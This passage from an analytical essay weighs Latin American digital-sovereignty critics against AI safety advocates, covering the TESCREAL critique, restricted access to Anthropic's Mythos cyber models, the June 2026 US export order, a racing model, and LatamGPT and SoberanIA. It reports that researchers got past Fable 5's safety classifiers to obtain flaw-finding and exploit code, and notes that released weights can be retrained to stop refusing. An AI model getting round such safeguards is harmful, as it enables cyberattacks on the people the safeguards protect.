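Much of the industry hates regulation, but this is weaker evidence against the capture charge than people sometimes suggest. Movia's example is Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist who wants as few rules as possible and warns that China will win if the United States hesitates. Investors in start-ups are among the people who would lose if rules favoured established companies, so we would expect Andreessen to oppose regulation if the charge were true.

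### Shared money, people and beliefs

The broadest attack on the safety movement comes from Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres. Gebru is a computer scientist who works on bias in algorithms and founded the research institute DAIR. Torres is a philosopher and historian of human extinction, and was a longtermist for years before turning against the movement. Their 2024 paper argues that a cluster of related ideologies drives the effort to build AGI. They call it TESCREAL, an acronym that Torres admits is a mouthful. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a transcript of a conversation between the two, Torres explains what the letters stand for:

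- Transhumanism: people should use technology to enhance themselves radically.
- Extropianism: the first organised transhumanist movement, from the early 1990s.
- Singularitarianism: AI will at some point start improving itself and leave human intelligence far behind.
- Cosmism: people should go on to colonise space and re-engineer the universe.
- Rationalism: people can and should train themselves to think and decide better.
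- Effective altruism: people should use evidence to find out how their money and time can do the most good.
- Longtermism: the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today.

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) lists what Gebru and Torres think these ideologies have in common. They descend from, or are closely tied to, transhumanism, which eugenicists developed in the twentieth century, and many people belong to several of the communities. The ideologies promise paradise and warn of apocalypse. Gebru and Torres also find discriminatory attitudes throughout, including a preoccupation with IQ and support for the work of Charles Murray, whom they regard as a scientific racist. The bundle also has extremely rich supporters, including current and former billionaires Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman, Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, Marc Andreessen and Sam Bankman-Fried.

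The argument about safety is separate from this history, and stronger. An engineer can test a bridge because she knows what it is for, but nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody can list what it should and should not do. Companies build such systems anyway, using huge amounts of energy and data sets too big to document, and the damage falls mostly on marginalised people. The same companies can describe themselves as safety organisations by presenting AGI as a danger to humanity. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* accuses the movement of using the language of safety to evade accountability while power becomes more centralised.

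Torres distinguishes accelerationists, who think AGI will probably not kill everyone, from doomers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who think it may well do so. Torres thinks both camps want roughly the same future, with digital minds spreading through space, so on this view the doomers' fear makes little difference.

The claim about money and staff has some basis. Gebru says that Anthropic received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruism, and Movia notes that at least two members of OpenAI's board in November 2023 belonged to the movement. In his account, the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been fully honest with it. Microsoft, the main investor, offered him a job, and 500 of the 770 employees signed a letter demanding his return. He was back within days, and two board members lost their seats. The board never fully explained its decision, though many people assumed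 that it concerned how fast to develop AI. If so, the movement had people near the top of the company but did not share the investors' interests, and it lost when their interests conflicted.

An idea's origin also does not determine whether it is true. Whether a company could sell an army an AI system with a hidden loyalty depends on engineering and inspection, and a person can worry about it without wanting to live forever or colonise anything. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about taxes and jobs does not depend on transhumanism either.

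The bundle also includes people with opposing views on policy. Andreessen wants hardly any regulation of AI, while Yudkowsky wants governments to halt frontier development. Placing both in one movement may explain their shared influences, but it does little to help a legislator decide which of them to oppose. Gebru and Torres accept that not everyone who works on AGI holds these beliefs. They want developers to build well-defined systems for particular purposes instead of AGI, and many people who fear an AI catastrophe would welcome that change.

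Still, money influences which questions researchers study, even when nobody interferes with the answers. That part of the critique survives all these objections.

### The critique in Latin America

Some of these distinctions disappear when Latin American authors take up the critique. In CONPEDI's *Direito, Governança e Novas Tecnologias IV* (2025), a volume of Brazilian legal research, Marco Antonio Compassi Brun and Fernanda Viero da Silva describe "TESCREALismo" as one of three instruments, alongside digital colonialism and digital sovereignty, that keep the United States, China and the big technology companies in control. They use "digital sovereignty" to mean the control that dominant countries already have, whereas the Brazilian network uses it to mean something that weaker countries should try to gain.

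Brun and da Silva see the bundle as an ideology of acceleration in which technology's effects on society matter little or not at all. This describes some investors fairly but fits effective altruism badly. Brun and da Silva themselves say that effective altruists are concerned with ethical questions about the future and the use of new technology. They don't mention that some people in the bundle want AI development to slow down or stop. A Brazilian law student who knew the subject only from this paper would probably assume that safety advocates were a kind of lobbyist.

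Malacalza's "technoreligions" are similar, though he does not use the acronym. He means digital utopias from Silicon Valley and Shenzhen, which offer technology as salvation and treat AI as an end in itself. Including China makes his version more useful to a region that buys from both China and the United States.

Movia distinguishes effective altruists from accelerationists, which makes his objection harder to answer. He sees both groups as rich, powerful, unelected people who believe they know what is best for humanity. He describes the 2023 open letter as asking AI laboratories to pause for six months so that humanity could reflect, then adds "o sea, ellos" (that is, them). He wants people in the global South to design AI on different principles, as a form of resistance to surveillance and automation.

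Safety advocates could be right about every danger and still have no good reply to this objection, because being right about a risk does not give anyone the authority to decide what everybody else should do about it. Davidson and colleagues propose oversight by legislatures and courts, which partly answers the objection, but the legislature they mostly have in mind is the US Congress, and Movia cannot vote in its elections.

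### Why safety advocates keep their distance

Latin American governments have very little influence over the companies that build frontier models, so a young Chilean who wants to reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe might reasonably conclude that she should move to London. Some people who have looked into such careers agree, with regret, that the best opportunities are in the United States, China, Britain and the European Union, even though many newcomers would rather work on something local.

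This argument is persuasive about decisions on training and release, but less so about testing. Safeguards tend to work worse in languages with less training data and in messages that mix languages, and fixes made in English often don't carry over. The Brazilian test MiJaBench found that how often a model refuses harmful requests can change sharply depending on which minority group they target. A researcher in Goiânia is better placed to find such faults than one in San Francisco. Latin Americans are also heavy users of AI, so the companies have a commercial reason to listen.

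Another complaint is that the Brazilian debate has no focus. It covers a European-style AI law, a national AI strategy, disinformation and social network regulation, often in the same conversation. One Brazilian who has worked on AI's effects for about three years finds the debate both too ambitious and not ambitious enough, and blames this on uncertainty about what the Brazilian state wants from AI. That seems fair, since Lula has wavered on whether Brazil should compete with the leading powers.

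Some safety advocates also worry that more sovereignty will mean more AI developers. LatamGPT, the open model that Chile's CENIA coordinates, has no publicly known programme of safety evaluations or tests for dangerous capabilities, though it is far too weak for this to be alarming. Still, anyone who believes that each additional frontier project adds to the risk of disaster will be reluctant to help a movement that might eventually start such a project. This worry is reasonable in response to Lula's more ambitious statements. It makes less sense as a reason to avoid the Rede pela Soberania Digital, whose demands are mostly about public data, contracts and audits.

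### A small field with foreign money

There are few people who might have cleared up these misunderstandings. The largest AI safety community in Latin America is probably the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, which has a couple of hundred members, many of them connected to the University of Buenos Aires. It offers courses, a paper discussion club, and weekly workshops where participants reproduce recent safety research in code. A six-month scholarship called AISAR gives students a mentor and a stipend. Members have published on whether a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing, and on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Much of this work comes from hackathons and workshops, which lack the computing power and continuity of a laboratory.

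Brazil has AI Safety Brazil, which covers risks from bias to catastrophe, and CEGIA, which has brought safety into governance debates. The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales studies global catastrophic risks in Spanish and covers Latin America, but it is based in Spain.

Two of the best-known programmes have closed. Condor Camp, which Brazilians founded, and the AI Futures Fellowship at ITAM, a university in Mexico City, both introduced students to AI safety. The oldest regional effort dates only from 2022, so there are few senior people to hire the students these programmes trained. No Latin American university has a technical AI safety laboratory, and no government in the region has a working AI safety institute.

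Nearly all the money for AI safety work in Latin America comes from abroad, much of it from effective altruists. One Brazilian roughly estimates that the main funder, Open Philanthropy, has given about $800,000 in a handful of grants to build up the field there. Amazon's cloud division takes in that much every two or three minutes. Other organisations in the same movement have given smaller sums. When Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, effective altruists across the region had to cancel outreach that FTX would have funded.

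Open Philanthropy, an American foundation now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of the billionaires on Gebru and Torres's list. It is therefore reasonable for a Brazilian university to wonder whether a safety programme would make it look like a branch of somebody else's project.

But sovereignty projects have the same funding problem. LatamGPT's larger contributors include Amazon's cloud division and CAF, the regional development bank. If money from an American technology fortune discredits a reading group in Buenos Aires, Amazon's money should presumably count against a model meant to make the region less dependent on companies like Amazon. In both cases it would be more useful to ask what the funder can veto.

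### Whether distrust kept them apart

Latin American sovereignty networks and AI safety organisations do not appear to have signed any of the same public statements or to run any projects together. A few efforts, including MiJaBench, combine their concerns. Two Brazilian policy institutes, CEBRI and ITS-Rio, have proposed an AI Safety and Opportunities Institute to advise a country that uses frontier models but does not build them. The proposed institute has no budget or legal mandate yet. Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338, covers general-purpose models, systemic risk and the reporting of serious incidents, and would ban autonomous weapons. None of these efforts is known to have come from an agreement between the two groups.

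Distrust does not seem to be the main cause of this gap. If it were, we would expect to find invitations that critics refused or joint projects that broke up over a funder, but no such case is publicly known. The Rede pela Soberania Digital's silence about catastrophic risk looks more like a lack of contact than hostility. The sharpest criticism comes from academic articles, and nothing suggests that the people who negotiate with Brazilian ministries take their strategy from those articles.

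A shortage of people and money explains more, because it accounts for both the missing joint projects and the safety field's failures in places where sovereignty critics had no say, such as the lack of a permanent laboratory. A field that struggles to keep its student programmes open will not have staff to spare for building a coalition.

The groups also work in different places and have different targets. Safety researchers in Buenos Aires meet at hackathons and workshops and write for developers and colleagues abroad. The Brazilian network meets with unions and social movements and wants changes in public contracts. A student testing whether a model hides its reasoning has no obvious reason to contact a Brazilian union. But the lack of shared venues only partly explains the distrust, at least in Brazil, where the drafters of the AI bill held about a dozen public hearings over several years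 that both groups could have attended.

Distrust may still matter indirectly. If universities are wary of effective altruist money, the safety field stays small and keeps relying on that money, which gives universities more reason to be wary. Too few programmes have existed to show how strong this effect is. A safety laboratory funded by a Brazilian science agency would help show whether sovereignty critics object to the ideas or mostly to the funders, since critics who object mostly to the funders would be willing to work with it.

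## Disagreement over access: spread powerful models or hold them back

The two groups would disagree about who should have the most powerful models even if nobody doubted anyone's motives. Sovereignty critics want countries like Brazil to have them on terms that a foreign company or government cannot change at will. Many safety advocates want fewer people to have the most dangerous ones, at least until defences catch up. This disagreement became concrete in 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted access to a model that was unusually good at breaking into computers. In June, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreigners from that model's successor and a safer version of it.

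"Access" can mean using a model on the developer's servers or holding a copy of its weights. A ministry can find security flaws in its own software using a model on the developer's servers, but it needs the weights if it wants to be able to continue whatever the US government decides. Sovereignty critics and AI safety advocates disagree much less about who should be able to use the models than about who should hold the weights.

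### Who got Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan a general release. The model can read a program, find a flaw that would let an attacker in, and write code to exploit it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine by connecting to it. It also found a flaw in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times. Attackers could use the same skill, so Anthropic offered the model only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations whose software many others rely on.

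Accounts of the membership differ. La Nación's *El nuevo modelo de IA de Anthropic dispara alarmas globales* counts 11 named partners, all American, among a group of more than 40. Anthropic's page counts the 11, which include Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase, separately from more than 40 unnamed organisations. Anthropic later put the earlier total at roughly 50 in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), when it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries on 2 June.

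The company did not name the new members and has refused to list the countries. The Financial Times published a list, which the Australian trade site IDM repeats: Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India and eight European countries. This list has 14 countries, so at least two are missing, and one of them could in principle be Latin American.

Anthropic estimates that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The number of people affected is a sensible basis for deciding whose software to fix first, but in Latin America only Brazil and Mexico have that many inhabitants. An attack on a company that supplied power to every home in Uruguay would affect far fewer.

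Folha's *Brasil fica de fora de projetos avançados de OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026) reported in September that authorities in seven Latin American countries were having trouble getting Mythos, and that only American and European authorities had it. Brazil has not joined Pax Silica, the US-led initiative on chips, AI and minerals whose members were supposed to get priority for American technology. That may not explain its lack of access, because ministers and agency heads at a conference in Cancún said that four members, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and El Salvador, had no access either. Two Brazilian officials, speaking anonymously, said they had approached Anthropic and learned that admission depended on the company's top management. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, which has a similar programme called Daybreak, answered the newspaper's questions about working with the region.

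Folha covered governments, so a bank or software company in the region may have joined without saying so. Nobody has publicly identified one.

In October Anthropic changed the rules. It began moving Glasswing's members into a wider scheme, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, with three levels of access:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it covers | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
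|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking for flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on systems in order to test them | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Testing critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | 25 | None |

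All three include Mythos models, so a security researcher in Quito with a passport and a paid account can apply. The published requirements concern identity, security precautions and the work itself rather than nationality. The price has also fallen. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens (the word fragments developers bill by) for what a customer sends and $125 for what the model writes. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives starting prices of $8 and $40 for the current version.

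The October rules greatly weaken the complaint that the region cannot get access at all, but a narrower complaint remains. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government, so a Brazilian team that wanted to test its country's interbank payments at that level would have to submit to a review involving a foreign state.

### What a defender loses by waiting

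Many of Glasswing's benefits reach people who never joined it. By June its first members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. When they fix a browser or an operating system, a ministry in Asunción can install the fix like everybody else. Anthropic has also set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for people who maintain open-source software, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Latin American governments use a lot of open-source software.

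But Rodolfo Avelino, a computer scientist at the Brazilian university Insper, told Folha that attackers can study a published fix and reconstruct the flaw within days, and often within hours. An organisation that takes three weeks to install updates is exposed for most of that time. If Glasswing's members publish fixes much faster than before and other organisations install them no faster, the programme could leave slow organisations worse off for a while. More access to Mythos would not solve this problem, since slow organisations mostly need staff who can test and install updates.

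Software that only one country uses is a different problem. Nobody in California is likely to check a Brazilian state's tax system for mistakes, so no repair will come from abroad. A local team with a good model could do this work, which the existing members will not. Patrick Rinski, who leads Palo Alto Networks' security consultants in Latin America, says that a job which used to take two years took four months and came out better. His company is a Glasswing partner and sells this kind of work, so he has a reason to praise the tool. Latin American organisations can also get some of the benefit by hiring an American company like his, though that would make them more dependent.

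### Nineteen days in June

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Anyone could buy Fable 5, while Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing members.

On 12 June, the US government used its powers over exports to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in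 real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the grounds. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that when it repeated the exercise with other models, weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If so, the government withdrew Fable 5 over something that anyone could already do with competing models.

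That account comes from Anthropic, the company with the most to lose, which says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The government may have known something else. Outsiders could at least repeat Anthropic's comparison if somebody published the prompts.

On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier. According to 9to5Mac, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed an export licence because it had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future releases and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted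 partners.

The suspension probably did little direct damage in Latin America, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and hardly anyone can have come to depend on it. A similar order against a model that had run a country's benefits system for two years would do much more damage.

### The state's hand on the switch

Critics of Big Tech tend to picture a company deciding whom to serve. Lula, for example, complained at the UN General Assembly in September that "tecno-oligarcas" (techno-oligarchs) act without regard for the international scientific panel on AI. This picture fits the events of April quite well, since Anthropic's management chose the members of Glasswing. In June, though, the elected government of one country overruled the company. Anthropic publicly called the order a mistake and complied the same day.

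A Latin American customer can therefore lose access in two ways. Anthropic can withdraw a user's special access at its own discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. The US government can also withdraw the model from everyone, or only from people of certain nationalities, even if Anthropic wants to keep serving them. No foreign customer took part in the talks that brought Fable 5 back.

The same government also uses the model. Expansión's *Estados Unidos usa Claude Mythos para labores de seguridad* (2026), citing anonymous sources in the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had provided Mythos to the National Security Agency (NSA) for operations that remain unclear. In 2013, leaked documents showed that the NSA had spied on Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff. A Brazilian official who hears that Washington is keeping a hacking tool away from dangerous users may reasonably wonder whether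 the NSA is a dangerous user too.

Nationality is a poor way of sorting safe users from dangerous ones. The June order barred a Colombian who protects a hospital's network but not an American fraudster. A serious foreign intelligence service could probably find an American citizen or company to open an account for it. The best defence of the rule is that a government that fears an immediate danger can act quickly, without first working out which foreigners are harmless. This argument gets weaker each day the rule stays in force, and weaker still when the company cannot apply the rule. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from an American law firm, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. If companies start checking, the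 next order could cut off only foreigners, who would then have fewer allies when they complained.

The alternative discussed in June would have granted access by country instead of by person. El Financiero's *En medio de la geopolítica de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), a Mexican column, describes talks among leaders of the G7, which has no Latin American members, about giving "trusted partners" access to such models under special conditions.

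### Why safety advocates want an off switch

A safety advocate could find the same nineteen days reassuring. Somebody discovered a way round a powerful model's safeguards, the model came off the market within days, and when it returned the developer had fixed the problem for every user at once. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government may have overreacted, but being able to withdraw a model quickly is useful even if that power is sometimes used at the wrong time.

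None of this is possible once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without classifiers and retrain it to stop refusing. The developer cannot see what people ask it, and nobody can take back the copies if a serious problem appears later. Theft of the weights has much the same result. Criminals who already attack the region are among the people who want such a tool. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after a ransomware gang attacked its finance ministry and other agencies.

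Theft of weights is a weaker argument against letting foreigners use a model on the developer's servers, since the weights stay on those servers. An attacker could still break into a customer's account. Suppose each member of a programme has a 0.1% chance of a break-in in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 members, the chance of at least one break-in is about 18%, and with 1,000 members it is about 63%. A break-in is much less serious than losing the weights, because the developer can close a stolen account. But the risk explains why Anthropic makes applicants replace their API keys (the passwords that programs use) at least every seven days.

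Anthropic admits that the restricted approach is also hard to scale. It expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced tools. A programme that large cannot depend on its operator knowing each member personally.

### Why sovereignty critics want the weights

The simplest argument for openness is independence, and the June suspension strengthened it. A firm in São Paulo that ran an open model on its own machines would have operated as usual on Saturday, 13 June.

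Local adaptation is another reason to release model weights. A university with the weights can train a model further on Brazilian court decisions, or on a language such as Guarani that matters little to a company in San Francisco. Developers of closed models sometimes let customers do limited further training, but the adapted model stays on the developer's servers and may disappear when the original is retired.

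Openness can also help with defence. By default, Anthropic keeps the data of everyone in its verification programme to watch for misuse. A Brazilian agency that used Mythos to inspect the national tax system could leave a list of the system's weaknesses with an American company, where American authorities might be able to demand it. The monitoring is the reason to trust the arrangement from a safety point of view, but it may deter the agency from taking part. Anthropic is preparing to let eligible organisations store this data in cloud infrastructure they control. That would remove part of the conflict, though the agency would still depend on the company for the model.

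These arguments are strong for most of what governments do. A model can summarise court files or answer questions about pensions without being close to the frontier, and few safety advocates would worry if every ministry in the region downloaded one. The dispute is about the few models that could help somebody cause a disaster. Releasing the weights of those models would free a ministry in Lima from American control, but it would also put other people at risk, because anyone else could download the weights and use them without that control.

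### Chinese models as a way out

Since the leading American companies keep their best models closed, a Latin American buyer who wants model weights will often look to Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, has also published the weights of earlier models in the series. If Kimi K2.7 can find the flaws that prompted the June order, then the order kept Fable 5 from a defender in Bogotá but left a tool within reach that is comparable, at least for that task. Anthropic's result does not show that Kimi matches Mythos, because the company stresses that the Amazon technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

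A customer who moves from an American API to Chinese weights trades one kind of dependence for another, milder in some ways. The Chinese government cannot switch off a copy in Medellín, though it could stop Chinese companies from publishing the next version. Having the weights also lets the customer test a model more thoroughly for the hidden loyalties that worry Davidson and colleagues, but no known test can rule them out.

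Safety advocates worry about these models for the same reason that buyers like them. If a Chinese company publishes the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos, every precaution in Glasswing will lose most of its value. American restrictions might hasten this by giving foreign customers a reason to choose Chinese suppliers, who could then afford to develop better models. Nobody has measured this effect, and it might be small, but a policy that pushes friendly governments towards models without safeguards would work against its own safety goals.

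Anthropic's answer is partly geopolitical. It wrote in April that Mythos's abilities were one more reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". This complicates an alliance between sovereignty critics and safety advocates. Sovereignty critics see a safety programme that is also part of a contest between great powers, in which their countries may or may not count as allies. Safety advocates who oppose racing have nearly the same objection.

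### How much time restriction buys

Holding a model back makes sense only if defenders use the time. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and could release them without safeguards against misuse. That would give the chosen defenders a head start of about 8 to 14 months, counting from the announcement in April.

A thorough inspection takes four months by Rinski's figure, so an organisation that joined in early June would finish in early October, before other companies were expected to catch up. If a Brazilian agency applied for Red Team Access on 6 October, got in after two weeks and worked at the same speed, it would finish in late February 2027. By then, other companies would have had comparable models since December on Anthropic's shorter estimate, while on the longer one the agency would have about three months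 left to repair what it had found. Starting four and a half months late could easily use up most of the benefit.

The forecast deserves some caution because Anthropic has an interest in sounding urgent and well ahead. The forecast was also about AI companies in general, some of which will keep their models closed, so open-weight models may take longer. OpenAI may have caught up already. In Anthropic's own table, the earlier Mythos 5.1 scores 61.7% on a test of cyberattack scenarios and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scores 61%, though the comparison is rough because the two companies used different tasks.

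A short lag before open models catch up is a better argument for admitting defenders quickly than for giving up on restriction. If attackers will have an equivalent tool in eight months regardless, keeping it from Chile's public-sector defenders for six of those months protects very little and leaves Chile only two months to prepare. If the lag were five years, Chile could wait, and there would be far more reason to limit access while the developer improved its safeguards. So a safety advocate who expects open models to catch up soon should probably agree with the sovereignty critics about who gets to use a model like Mythos, even while opposing the publication of its weights.

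### What would narrow the dispute

No procedure will reconcile someone who thinks a model's weights could help kill a great many people with someone who insists on having those weights. But the events of 2026 were mostly about the use of models rather than possession of their weights, and the two sides have more room to agree on use.

Published criteria for safeguards would help outsiders judge release decisions. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had the safeguards needed for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities. A week later it released Fable 5 to everyone, describing its safeguards as the strongest it had ever applied. Perhaps Anthropic finished the necessary safeguards that week, or perhaps blocking most cybersecurity requests made this a different kind of release from the one it had described. Outsiders could not tell, because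 there was no public standard that the safeguards had to meet.

After the suspension, Anthropic proposed scoring each way round a model's safeguards on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain it

By Anthropic's account, the June case would score very low on the first point, because even its small Haiku 4.5 model could write the same demonstration, and low on the second. A government bound by such a scale would have had trouble justifying a worldwide shutdown. The proposal covers only attacks on safeguards, not which organisations or countries should get a restricted model. Anthropic is also drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, so critics worried about regulatory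 capture could easily object. It could be useful to include a public body from outside the United States in the drafting.

Refused applicants also need someone other than Anthropic to appeal to. Under the October rules they can reapply after seven days, but the same company decides again. That is enough for a firm that forgot to attach a certificate, but it does little for one that thinks Anthropic misjudged it. For its own releases, Anthropic wants something better. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe ones, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Such a law could help the company avoid a repeat of 12 June. To help a hospital in Lima, it would also have to give foreign customers notice and reasons, and perhaps let public defenders keep their access for a fixed period unless the evidence concerned them.

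Neither group has a good reason to oppose early access for foreign public-sector cyber defenders who meet the same security conditions as American ones. Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, already asked in April for every institution to have Mythos, both for fair competition and to prevent misuse, according to Portfolio's *Kiszivárogtak a részletek a veszélyes AI-modellről* (2026). Government teams can now apply for Red Team Access if they name the team and its leader, show that someone with authority approves each test, and provide proof of skill. Many ministries would struggle to find qualified staff and to meet the other requirements, such as background checks and phishing-resistant sign-in.

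Money would help Latin American governments more than another statement of principle. Anthropic has promised up to $15 million to help American state, local, tribal and territorial governments defend themselves against cyberattacks, and California and Texas have joined, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. The Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul, whose courts relied on Amazon's cloud to keep working through a flood, needs similar help.

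## Disagreement over the race: regional models, slowdowns and who decides

Latin American institutions are also building their own models. A safety advocate who opposes racing might count each institution as another competitor. Whether that is fair depends on how extra competitors make a race more dangerous, and on whether institutions in Santiago or the Brazilian state of Piauí are competing at all.

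### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team can go faster by skimping on safety. The model has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*.
- *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When it is low, cutting precautions gives a team a big advantage.
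- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- *e* is enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. At 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0.

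Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams then choose the same safety level, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the expected gain equals this loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or stay at full safety if that number is above 1. Below full safety, the risk of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*).

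If *µ* is 1, dropping every precaution gives a team as much advantage as the whole range of capability. The paper's formulas then give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

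The percentages depend entirely on the chosen numbers and are not forecasts. But in the pattern they show, more teams and more hostility make a disaster more likely. Less obviously, so does knowing more about capabilities, because a team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to gamble.

Adding teams to the race doesn't always make it more dangerous. If capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, only the weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field.

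The model assumes that there is one prize and that only the winner's carelessness can hurt anyone. Real companies have released one AI model after another for years, and nobody knows where the finish line is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) drops some of these assumptions and has every firm's research add to a shared risk of disaster. In such a model, even a developer in last place can do harm if its research is itself dangerous.

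The 2013 model also draws every team's capability from the same range, so it can't represent a team that starts hopelessly behind. We can still work out how such a team would affect the race when everyone's capability is public. The leader sets its safety at the gap between itself and the second team, divided by *e*, and no other team affects that decision. A team more than one point behind the leader could not win even if it took no precautions and the leader took every possible one. Adding such a team would raise *n* without making anyone less careful.

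### LatamGPT and SoberanIA

LatamGPT is an open model meant to reflect Latin America's languages and institutions better than imported models do. According to Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025), the model's builders collected more than 8 terabytes of text from over 30 institutions, including court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia. Several Chilean municipalities were testing it to reduce school dropout and improve health services.

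LatamGPT's builders started from Meta's Llama. Brookings put the model at around 50 billion parameters, but Convergencia Research's *How Latam-GPT was built, the LLM made by and for Latin America* (2026), published after the model's release in February 2026, gives 70 billion and names Llama 3.1 as the base. The later figure is probably right, since Meta published Llama 3.1 in a 70-billion size but not a 50-billion one.

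Starting from Llama saved a great deal of work, but an adapted model inherits traits from its base, including how it splits words into pieces and some of its cultural biases. The general manager of Chile's CENIA expects the project to take at least a decade to represent the region's full diversity. If Meta stops publishing its models' weights, the developers will need another base for any much stronger version.

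SoberanIA is closer to a commercial product. The government of Piauí, which has one of Brazil's smaller state economies, leads it with support from two federal ministries. Agência Brasil's *Novo programa de IA para serviço público inclui segurança e educação* (2026) reports that SoberanIA went on sale to other public bodies on 19 May 2026, after more than a year of use in Piauí. Its six products include a service for reporting crimes by voice message, a generator of teaching materials and an assistant that reads administrative files. The governor, Rafael Fonteles, said Brazil was no longer just a consumer of foreign AI. São Tomé and Príncipe and Cape Verde have shown interest in SoberanIA, according to Correio Braziliense's *A receita piauiense para ganhar relevância no mercado de tecnologia* (2026).

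The language model behind these products, Soberano 1, has 30 billion parameters. Brasil 247's *O papel das Estatais brasileiras na Corrida por uma IA Soberana*, an opinion column that strongly favours the project, says Amazon's cloud division helped train the model and Oracle is part of the commercial arrangement. Telebras, the state telecommunications company, keeps the most sensitive government data in a secure room in Brazil. The column presents this as a sensible division of labour, in which foreign companies supply scale and the Brazilian state keeps control of its citizens' data. Mondaq, however, describes the model as trained in Brazil on local infrastructure. Both accounts could be true if Amazon used servers in Brazil, but "local" would then refer only to where the machines were.

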